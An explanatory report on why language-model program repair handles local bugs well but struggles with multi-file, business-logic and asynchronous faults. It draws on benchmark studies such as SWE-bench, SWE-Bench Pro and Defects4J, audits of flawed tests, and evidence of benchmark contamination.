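# Why language models repair local bugs well and struggle with multi-file, business-logic and asynchronous faults

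## How automated repair works and what the four kinds of fault are

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. A fault, or bug, is a defect that makes a program behave wrongly, for example by crashing, printing the wrong total or losing an order. Researchers worked on the problem for years before language models arrived, and many of their tools generated large numbers of small changes to a program and kept any that made its tests pass. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a fix directly from the code and a description of the problem. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists two repair systems that use these models from 2022 and thirty from 2024.

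Language models repair faults best when the fault, the evidence for it and the fix are all in one place. They have had more trouble when a fix spans several files, when the code breaks an unwritten business rule, or when the failure depends on the order of events. This gap has shrunk quickly, so any figure for it needs a date and a model name.

### The repair task

A repair tool starts with a faulty program and some evidence of the fault. Sometimes the evidence is a failing test, a small piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. Often it is only a bug report in ordinary prose. The tool returns a patch, a set of proposed edits, in which each block of consecutive edited lines is called a hunk. The patch is then checked against the test suite, the project's collection of tests. Whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is right is called the test oracle, and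 in most repair research the oracle is the test suite.

Take a small web shop that ships orders of €50 or more free of charge. A customer complains of paying for shipping on an order of exactly €50. Repair takes three steps:

1. **Localise.** The tool finds the files, functions and lines that must change. Here that is the line that compares the order total with 50.
2. **Edit.** The tool writes the patch, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".
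3. **Validate.** The tool, or whoever is evaluating it, runs tests on the patched program.

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages before localisation. The first is interpreting the report, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, and the second is collecting relevant material from the code, the documentation and the project's history.

Validation uses two kinds of test. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and should pass on the repaired one. For example, it might fill a basket with €50 of goods and check that shipping is free. Regression tests passed before the patch and should still pass after it, so they guard against fixes that break something else. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, argue that evaluators should report the two results separately, because a patch can easily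 pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### From a single answer to a coding agent

In one-shot repair, the model gets a single prompt and returns a patch without running anything. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models this way. The researchers used a keyword search to find files that resembled the bug report, then pasted those files into the prompt. In almost half of the tasks, even with room for 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the search found none of the files that the real fix had changed, and the model had no way to look for them itself.

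Scripted pipelines came next, the best known being *Agentless* (2024). Its script has the model narrow the search from files to functions to lines, write several candidate patches, and then write tests that reproduce the reported problem. The script ranks the patches using those tests and the existing regression tests, and submits the top one. According to *PatchPilot* (2025), the drawback is that the steps run in only one direction, so if every patch fails validation, the pipeline cannot go back and change where it located the fault.

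A coding agent is a model in a loop with tools, which lets it return to earlier steps. The model outputs a command, such as one to search the code, open a file, edit it or run the tests, and the surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's Codex CLI, a commercial agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. For the shipping fault, an agent might search for "shipping", write a test with a €50 basket, confirm that it fails, change the comparison and run the whole suite before submitting the fix.

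Yang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which a human-written script determines the next step, from agents, in which the model does. Chen and colleagues name four drawbacks of agents: the model's growing input, badly chosen actions, expense and difficulty recovering from errors. Many current systems combine the two approaches, with the model choosing its own searches and tests within a fixed outline.

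Comparisons between kinds of fault depend partly on which files the system could read. A one-shot system may fail on a fault that spans two files only because the second file was never in the prompt. If an agent could have opened that file and still failed, lack of access doesn't explain the failure.

### Why a patch that passes may still be wrong

A patch is plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct if it makes the program do what it should on every input the program is meant to handle. Tests cover only some of those inputs, so a plausible patch can be incorrect.

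The distinction became hard to ignore in 2015, when *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, by Qi, Long and colleagues, re-examined the patches produced by GenProg, an influential older repair tool. GenProg had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects, but the study found correct patches for only 2. Many patches were not even plausible, because some of the acceptance tests ignored the program's output and checked only that it exited without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, which stops a feature failing by removing it.

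Language models produce subtler versions of the same thing. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had switched off automatic evaluation and tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy rejected it with an error about imaginary coordinates, though there were none. With evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned a value that Python treats as true whatever the input. The developers' fix, which researchers call the gold patch, makes the code check explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch from CodeStory, a coding agent, skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The user's example then worked and the tests passed, but with evaluation off SymPy would also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

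*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in tests that let such patches through. Some tests never run the code the patch affects, while others run it but accept a result that looks right without checking the deeper requirement.

An agent that writes its own tests still has this problem, because it can misread the report and repeat the mistake in both the patch and the test. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 229 first-attempt patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-generated tests, but 50 of them failed the hidden evaluation. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches failed. Both models date from early 2025 or before.

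Tests can also reject a good patch, for instance by requiring the exact error message that the developers chose. Comparing a patch with the gold patch is not a reliable check either, because a correct patch can differ from it. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of the 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' version, and some changed a different place in the code.

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) showed the maintainers of three projects test-passing patches by agents from 2024 and 2025, and they would have rejected about half. Their reasons included poor code quality as well as outright failures. Unlike human contributors in a normal review, the agents had no chance to respond to comments.

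### How researchers build the benchmarks

A repair benchmark is a fixed collection of faults with tests that decide whether a patch counts. Two families recur throughout the research.

Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014), in *Defects4J*, published the first, a collection of 357 real bugs from Java programs. The current version has 854, from 17 open-source projects. Each comes as a pair of program versions, one faulty and one fixed. Someone must have reported the bug in the project's issue tracker, and the developers must have fixed it in a single commit (one recorded change to the code) that altered source code rather than settings or documentation. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the failure must not be random. The maintainers also remove by hand anything irrelevant to the fix, such as tidying up done at the same time, so the bugs are unusually well isolated for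 real software.

SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark of Jimenez and colleagues, is closer to a programmer's daily work. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code, where users report problems as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept those fixes that made at least one failing test pass. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the fix itself introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

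For each task the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, the code 438,000 lines. The developers' tests stay hidden until the model has submitted its patch. Then two groups of tests must all pass:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The typical task has one.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after. The typical task has 51.

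A system's resolution rate is the share of tasks for which its patch passes both groups of tests. It is a slightly mixed measure of bug repair, because some issues request new features. Jimenez and colleagues counted 442 issue labels that marked a bug and 167 that marked a feature.

Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks for which OpenAI hired 93 developers to weed out unfair tests. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark problems or their fixes (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026, *BenchChecker*).

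### Four kinds of fault in one web shop

A *local fault* is one that a programmer can understand and fix within a single function or a few adjacent lines. A *multi-file fault* needs matching edits in two or more files. A *business-logic fault* breaks a rule of the domain, such as how to calculate a refund, but the code still runs without error. An *asynchronous fault* appears only under some orderings of operations that overlap in time.

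The web shop has one of each:

- **Local:** the shipping code tests whether the total is greater than €50 when it should also accept exactly €50.
- **Multi-file:** a developer switched the catalogue file from euros to cents, but the basket and invoice files still treat the numbers as euros, so a €20 shirt costs €2,000.
- **Business-logic:** a customer who bought a jacket at a discount returns it, and the refund code pays back the full list price.
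- **Asynchronous:** two buyers order the last lamp at the same moment, and the shop sells it to both.

A bug can belong to more than one of these four categories because they describe different things. "Multi-file" describes the fix, "business-logic" describes the knowledge needed to write the fix, and "asynchronous" describes how the failure appears. Only "local" and "multi-file" exclude each other.

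| Fault | Where the fix goes | Knowledge it needs | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping at €50 | One line | The threshold, which the bug report gives | Every order of exactly €50 |
| Euros and cents | Basket and invoice files | The unit that each file expects | Every order |
| Refund at list price | One file, or more if the order record lacks the discount | The shop's refund policy | Every return of a discounted item |
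| Last lamp sold twice | Possibly one function | Which operations can overlap | Only when two orders coincide |

A single fault can be a multi-file, business-logic and asynchronous fault at once. Suppose the shop's policy lets a customer hold an item for ten minutes, and two overlapping requests violate it because the basket and stock files use different end times for the hold. Repairing this fault requires editing both files, knowing the policy and reasoning about timing.

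In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) similarly rate programming tasks in general by the scope of the change, from one function up to a whole project, and separately by its logical complexity. Restructuring code often takes little reasoning but changes files throughout a project, while a competition problem may be very hard even though its solution fits in one function. A model's success rate on multi-file faults is therefore weak evidence of how well it repairs business-logic or timing faults.

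The labels also depend on which fix is chosen. Switching the catalogue back to euros would fix the €2,000 shirt in one file, if the shop were willing to give up cents. Researchers usually count the files in the gold patch, which is practical but means that whether a fault is "multi-file" depends partly on how the developers chose to fix it.

Both benchmark families contain very unequal amounts of these kinds of fault. The average gold patch in SWE-bench edits 1.7 files and 33 lines, but a few very large patches raise those averages, and the typical one changes about 15 lines in a single function. Business rules like the refund example are probably scarce in both collections, since the projects are libraries and programming tools such as Django, SymPy and a Java charting package. These projects have their own domain rules, about calendars or astronomy for instance, but those are mostly public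 knowledge, unlike one shop's refund policy.

Asynchronous faults are the least likely of the four kinds to be included in these collections. Defects4J excludes tests that fail only intermittently. SWE-bench requires a test that fails before the fix, and its builders ran the tests once on the unfixed code. The double sale of the lamp might show up in one run out of a thousand, so a test for it would almost certainly pass that single run, and SWE-bench would omit the fault unless a developer had written a test that forces the two orders to collide.

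## Why small local faults are easy to repair

Take the web shop's shipping fault, which charges for shipping on an order of exactly €50. Suppose the code reads:

```
if total > 50:
    shipping = 0
else:
    shipping = 4.95
```

This fault is easy to repair because everything needed to fix it fits in a short prompt, the visible failure is close to its cause, there are few sensible edits, the correct line is a common way to write such code, and a test can quickly check the result. Many real faults, including some with equally short fixes, meet only some of these conditions.

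### The whole problem fits in view

A model needs four lines of code and the customer's complaint to fix the shipping fault. *MultiFixer* (2026), a repair system for faults with several hunks, makes the general point that a single-hunk repair typically needs only the faulty code and the test failure, while a multi-hunk repair needs context from across the repository.

Surrounding code can make even a tiny fault harder to repair. In *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair*, Mastora and Sullivan (2026) planted small bugs in C programs that describe hardware, then asked models to return a corrected version of each file without telling them where the bug was. On a single attempt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 90% of the time in files of 3 to 4 KB, but 38% and 45% of the time, respectively, in files of roughly 40 KB.

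File length probably explains only part of that drop. The long files were mainly encryption and audio-compression code, which is hard to follow at any length. The models also had to reproduce each file in full within 16,384 tokens. Seven of the eight bit-shift errors, which were hard for every model, were in the long files, but seven of 41 faults are too few to explain a gap of around 50 points. Within the long-file group, success also fell as the files got longer.

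### The failure points to the cause

Xiang, Xu and colleagues, in *Practical LLM-Based Function-Level Automated Program Repair*, measured how much a good failure report helps. They tested six models, including GPT-4, on 522 Defects4J bugs that each lie within one function. Given only the faulty function, the models correctly fixed 135 bugs on average. Adding either the error message or the code of the failing test raised the average to 187.

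These additions mostly exposed the root cause and rarely spelled out the fix. In one bug from Jackson, a Java library for reading data files, a function was supposed to return "null" when its input ran out. The error message, "Should get `null`, instead got: MissingNode", showed both the right value and the wrong one.

A clear failure can make it much less important to tell the model which line is faulty. When Xiang and colleagues told the models which line was wrong, the average rose from 135 to 165. When the prompt already included the failing test, the error message and the function's comments, the same information raised the average only from 214 to 223.

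For the shipping fault, a test would report that it expected a charge of 0 and got 4.95, and only one branch of the code produces 4.95. Wrong conditions are not always this easy to trace. *SemLoc* (2026), a study of fault localisation, found them the hardest pattern to locate. For two kinds of condition fault, a directly prompted model ranked the faulty line first in only 22% and 25% of cases. A wrong condition sends the program down the wrong branch, so the symptom appears later in the code. In the shop's code it appears only a few lines later, but if it appeared at the end of a 300-line checkout function, the same wrong operator would be much harder to find.

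### There are few edits to choose from

Most programming languages have six comparison operators, which leaves five alternatives to the one in the shipping code. Three test baskets are more than enough to choose between them:

| Operator | €50 basket (should be free) | €80 basket (should be free) | €20 basket (should pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` (current) | pays | free | pays |
| `>=` | free | free | pays |
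| `==` | free | pays | pays |
| `<=` | free | pays | free |
| `<` | pays | pays | free |
| `!=` | pays | free | free |

The €50 basket rules out two of the alternatives and the €80 basket rules out two more, leaving only "greater than or equal to". A tool could also lower the threshold to 49, which passes all three tests but gives free shipping on a €49.50 order, so that patch is plausible but incorrect.

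The number of possible fixes multiplies when a bug needs several edits. With five candidate edits in each of three places, there are 125 combinations, and a test that needs all three changes still fails when only two are right.

*Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) grouped 640 small bugs from programming contests by the shape of their fix. The simplest group, 251 bugs with one changed line in one hunk, was consistently the easiest to repair. Small fixes are also easier for newer models. *BRIEF* (November 2026) is an add-on that gives repair tools an assessed statement of what the fix should do. Its evaluation included Defects4J bugs that the repair agent RepairAgent had failed to fix without it. With the add-on and GPT-6-Luna, RepairAgent correctly fixed 157 of 397 single-hunk bugs (40%) and 49 of 364 multi-hunk bugs (13%).

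### The correct code is familiar

A language model learns from a vast amount of existing code and writes new code by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. This makes it well suited to repairing faults where the correct code is also the usual way to write it. An unclosed bracket is an extreme example, because the rules of the language allow almost no other repair. Models seldom make such mistakes themselves. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that syntax bugs were the rarest kind in model-written code, while functional bugs, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, were the most common.

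The shipping fault is in between. Without the complaint in the prompt, `> 50` looks as normal as `>= 50`. With it, a model can easily predict the correct operator, because programmers routinely write "€50 or more" as `>= 50`.

If familiarity matters, models should repair broken syntax more often than broken logic, and they do. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, collected 150 faulty programs by university students, each a single function in the language OCaml. Fifty had syntax errors, fifty had type errors (using text where the program needs a number, for example) and fifty had logical errors. Nine models tried each program five times. The top grade required a correct repair with no unnecessary changes, and the best three models earned it this often:

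| Model | Syntax | Type | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82% | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 76% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 72% | 68% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the models received different information for different kinds of error. For syntax and type errors, they also received the compiler's error message, which often shows where to look. For logical errors, they received the homework question but no test results, and they could have ignored the student's code and solved the exercise afresh. The lower scores for logical errors may therefore be due as much to the weaker evidence as to the difficulty of the faults. All three models date from early 2025 or before.

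An older and much larger experiment found the same ordering. In *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 plant 4,253 bugs in solutions to programming puzzles, then asked several models to fix them. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 repaired 94% of missing colons and 88% of cases that confused `=` with `==`. It repaired 73% of condition errors, the category closest to the shipping fault, and 63% of errors involving the wrong variable. Repair rates for reference errors, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, mostly fell between those for syntax and logic errors.

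Programs with several planted bugs were harder still, and GPT-4 fully repaired only 56% of those with four. The lower rate doesn't imply that each bug was harder to fix, because GPT-4 fixed about 80% of single bugs, and at that rate it would fix all four only 41% of the time if the fixes were independent.

How much worse models do on logic errors also depends on how much help they get. Xiang and colleagues later ran their own repair system, SRepair, on 590 of the logic bugs from *DebugBench*. With failing tests in the prompt and ten attempts per bug, it produced a passing patch for 556.

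### A quick test can reject bad guesses

A model doesn't have to be right the first time if its patches are easy to check. When Xiang and colleagues gave models only the faulty function and drew 200 patches per bug, 5.4% of the patches passed the tests and 29% did not compile. Yet the average model produced at least one passing patch for 188 of the 522 bugs. SRepair also gained from extra attempts, producing passing patches for 238 bugs with five attempts per bug, 272 with ten and 326 with a hundred. These patches are plausible, meaning that they pass the tests, but some will be wrong.

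The method needs a test that reaches the fault. One of the encryption programs that Mastora and Sullivan used supports keys of three lengths, but its built-in test covers only the shortest, so it misses any bug in the code for longer keys, however small. Mastora and Sullivan had to discard 75 candidate bugs because the available tests could not distinguish the faulty program from the correct one.

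### From one function to several

SRepair also allows a comparison between faults inside one function and faults that spread across several. It first gives GPT-4 the faulty code, its comments, the failing test and the error message, and GPT-4 writes a diagnosis and suggestions in prose. StarCoder2, a smaller and cheaper model, then turns these into code. Three of the researchers checked by hand whether each patch that passed the tests was correct.

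SRepair correctly fixed 227 of the 522 single-function bugs in Defects4J (43.5%) and 21 of the 143 multi-function bugs (14.7%). Its success rate was about three times as high on single-function bugs.

Those figures apply only when the faulty functions have already been identified. When SRepair relied on a separate tool to find them, it fixed 166 of the single-function bugs, or 32%. Not all of these bugs were tiny, as only 276 of the 522 had a fix in a single hunk and the rest needed edits at several points in the function.

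### Recognising a pattern or following the program

If familiar code accounts for so much of the advantage, models might be repairing faults without working out what the program does. *CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024), since extended to models from 2026, tested this on short Python programs into which people had inserted bugs. Each model had to repair the program and, separately, predict the buggy program's output on a test that exposed the bug. It also took two less direct tests of understanding.

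The older models repaired programs much more often than they correctly predicted their output. DeepSeekCoder 33B repaired 78% of the programs but predicted the output of only 42%. In models that predate "reasoning" training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, there was no meaningful association between repairing a program and predicting its output.

In one case, a function was supposed to multiply the odd digits of a number, so 5576543 should give 5 × 5 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 2,625. The faulty line also multiplied the running total by itself, so the function returned a 23-digit number. Gemini 1.5 Pro misidentified the faulty code and left out one of the fives when it traced the loop, but its patch was correct. The description "product of the odd digits" was enough to suggest the standard code.

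A model that fails the prediction may still have understood the repair, just as a human programmer could fix that line without calculating the 23-digit number. The models' written explanations are better evidence of how they reached a fix. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand read 288 explanations from successful repairs where the model had failed one or two of the three reasoning tasks. In 114 of them, the model succeeded through a shortcut, such as guessing the purpose from the function's name, or through a mistake that happened to lead to the right code.

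The researchers found that three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are exceptions and do trace execution when repairing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 99% of the programs, predicted 94% of the outputs and succeeded at all four tasks on 90% of the programs. With scores this high on the individual tasks, that 90% is only slightly above the 88% or so that would be expected if the four abilities were unrelated.

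The explanations support the exception more strongly for some models than for others. Among the sampled repairs, 2 of 13 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked like shortcuts or luck, compared with 6 of 22 by o4-mini and 14 of 25 by DeepSeek-R1. The samples are small, but the support from DeepSeek-R1 is weak. Pattern matching therefore explains much of what older models did, but less of what the best recent model does.

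Simple recall of published fixes is less likely to explain the Defects4J results. StarCoder2 produced passing patches for 36% of the single-function bugs, and for 35% of those left after Xiang and colleagues removed the bugs that appeared in its training data.

### Where local repair still fails

Small faults are easier to repair than large ones, but models don't fix every small fault. Even with *BRIEF* and GPT-6-Luna, RepairAgent failed to correctly fix 240 single-hunk bugs in Defects4J.

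Repeated attempts also help less than they used to. In the hardware experiment, GPT-4o fixed 53% of the bugs with one attempt and 70% with five. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 76% to 78%, because it usually wrote the same patch again. Fixing its remaining failures requires better evidence or a different approach.

Sometimes the missing evidence is not in the code at all. The customer who was charged for shipping on a €50 order assumed that €50 qualified for free shipping. If the shop's terms promise free shipping on orders "over €50", the original code was right and the repair introduces a fault. The two versions differ by one character, both are ordinary code, and nothing in the function shows which one the shop intended.

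## How large the gap is and how far the tests can be trusted

At the end of 2024, the leading coding agents resolved 55% to 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose gold patch changed one file, but only 8% to 25% of those whose gold patch changed several. By June 2026, the best generally available model passed at least 65% of the multi-file tasks. That improvement is only as trustworthy as the tests used to measure it, and audits in 2026 found serious flaws in both main benchmarks.

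### The gap in January 2025

The early figures come from Ganhotra's *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, which sorts the 500 tasks by how many files the developers changed in the gold patch. They changed one file in 429 tasks and more than one in 71. One leading system, listed as "Tools" and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 237 of the single-file tasks (55%) but only 8 of the multi-file tasks (11%).

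Two other systems in the top ten ran the same version of the same model:

| Program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single-file tasks resolved | Multi-file tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 237 of 429 (55%) | 8 of 71 (11%) |
| Agentless | 241 of 429 (56%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |
| OpenHands | 247 of 429 (58%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

OpenHands resolved ten more single-file tasks and ten more multi-file tasks than Tools did. This barely changed the single-file rate but more than doubled the multi-file rate, so the size of the gap depended a good deal on the program around the model.

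### Scores since then

The best overall score in Ganhotra's comparison was 55%. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score later rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled Anthropic's self-reported scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which has restricted access, and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, its general-release version.

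These totals don't separate single-file from multi-file tasks, but they do set a minimum for the multi-file pass rate. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it failed about 25 tasks. Even if all 25 were multi-file, it would have passed 46 of the 71 multi-file tasks, or 65%. The true rate is probably higher, since some of the failures were presumably single-file tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be harder than the original SWE-bench. It draws 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including business applications, and leaves out fixes of ten lines or fewer. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in 4.1 files. Like the original, it includes some requests for new features. In the first results, success fell sharply as the number of files rose. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of tasks with more than ten files, but there were only 20 to 30 such tasks.

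OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure matches the score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. Part of the rise came from more generous test conditions. GPT-5 scored the original 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with limits of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, it scored 25.9% within those limits and 41.8% under looser ones, so loosening the limits alone added about 16 points.

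Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also depend on the program the model runs in. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Safety reran the model for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and it scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 50.5% in an agent with only a command line. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, lists the same model at 59.1% with a different program. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the setup. The top score on Scale's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, is 61.5%, but the list leaves out Anthropic's fifth-generation models.

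Laboratories have begun to replace both benchmarks. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, has no SWE-bench score. It reports 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, two newer coding benchmarks, compared with 42.8% and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newer benchmarks use different tasks, so the lower scores don't mean models have got worse.

### Most Verified tasks are small

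Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. They used time estimates by the programmers who had originally checked the tasks, for an experienced engineer who already knows the code:

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
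| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Still, the ranking is plausible, since tasks with longer estimates also have longer patches.

About 87% of the tasks in Verified are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. The selection rules favoured small, self-contained faults. A system could fail every multi-file task and still score 86%, so the overall score was a poor guide to multi-file repair until it rose well above that level.

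### Strict tests and vague prompts make the gap look larger

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and demanded details of the code that the description didn't mention.
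- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first flaw. The issue is a request for diagrams that use the type labels in a program. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a patch without a function of that name fails even if its diagrams are correct.

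The second flaw appears in a SymPy task about finding roots in modular arithmetic. The developers fixed three issues in one pull request, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given the description of only one. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. That 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller check.

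OpenAI recommended Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of the tasks broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, all of which can make good patches fail. Other tests checked too little, which lets bad patches pass.

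Strict tests and missing requirements probably affect large fixes most. A fix across four files may add several functions, settings and messages, and the tests may refer to any of them, whereas changing one comparison operator introduces no new names. Suppose the web shop's developers had fixed the €2,000 shirt bug by adding a function called `format_cents`, which their tests then call. A model that divided by 100 in both the basket and invoice files would have failed those tests even though it had fixed the fault.

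Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the model a list of requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. Without this help, on the same code and tests, both models lost about two thirds of their successes, with GPT-5 falling from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. Some of it may reflect real difficulty, since the requirements also tell the model what the software should do.

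In a small check, however, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the Verified tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, since METR included weaker models, which often fail because their patches are wrong, while OpenAI examined tasks that a stronger model kept failing. As models improve and make fewer ordinary mistakes, unfair tests should account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

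### Weak tests make the gap look smaller

Between them, Ganhotra's ten systems passed 29 of the 71 multi-file tasks. In 20 of those 29, at least one system passed by changing only one file. For a Django task about email, the developers changed five files. Seven systems passed it, six of them by editing just one of those five. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, four systems passed without editing either of the two files that the developers had changed.

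Ganhotra acknowledges that some of these patches may be as good as the developers' version, or better. Others may be incomplete in ways that the tests don't catch. If the shop's tests checked only the basket, a patch to the basket file would pass while the invoice still charged €2,000 for a shirt.

Under either explanation, the agents of January 2025 were worse at real multi-file repair than their scores implied. If the tests were too weak, some of the passes were not repairs. If the 20 tasks could be fixed in one file, they don't belong in the multi-file group, and the ten systems between them passed only 9 of the other 51 tasks (18%), compared with 41% of the original 71.

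The same weakness affects Pro. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers chose insufficient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the investigating agents did so in only 4.1%. CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, estimated that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

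### Some models had seen the answers

A model that has memorized a published fix can reproduce it however many files it covers, so contamination can also hide a gap. OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the developers' change to Django's username check, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

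A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

This makes the 95% scores of June 2026 harder to interpret. If 82 tasks have serious flaws and Fable 5 failed only about 25 tasks, it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the style of the surrounding code, but recall is a likely explanation for others. The share of multi-file tasks that Fable 5 could repair without having seen the answer may therefore be lower than the 65% minimum, which covers only passing the tests.

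Wu and colleagues, in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how much contamination inflates scores. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the method relies on a model's text output and the public history of each project. It has two stages:

1. **Was the project in the training data?** The researchers choose code fragments that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. They show the model the start of each fragment and count how often it completes the rest exactly. If a model that had never seen the project would guess one in ten, it would get six or more out of 20 by luck only about 1% of the time.
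2. **Was the fix still there?** They check whether the developers' patch, or equivalent code, was in the project just before the model's training data ended. If the text comparison is unclear, they insert the later code into the faulty program and run the tests.

A task counts as contaminated if the answer to both questions is yes. On three open models with known training data, the method scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

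Wu and colleagues then removed the contaminated tasks from the results of the ten best Verified submissions as of October 2025. On tasks of one to four hours, every submission's success rate fell by at least 20% of its original value. These rates are based on few tasks. The leading submission, which used the model Doubao-Seed, solved 19 of 42 tasks (45%) before the removal and 9 of 25 (36%) after it, and two more successes among the 25 would have nearly eliminated the difference.

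Across all tasks, the fall shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, released in 2025. Doubao-Seed had the smallest fall among the 2025 models tested, compared with 8.7% for Claude 4, 10.3% for GPT-5 and 13.7% for o3.

Even these falls probably overstate the effect of memory, because the tasks left after filtering are harder. The filter kept 25 of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours but only 57 of the 194 shortest ones. Doubao-Seed's overall success rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. If the model had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered the overall rate to 76.3%, more than half of the fall.

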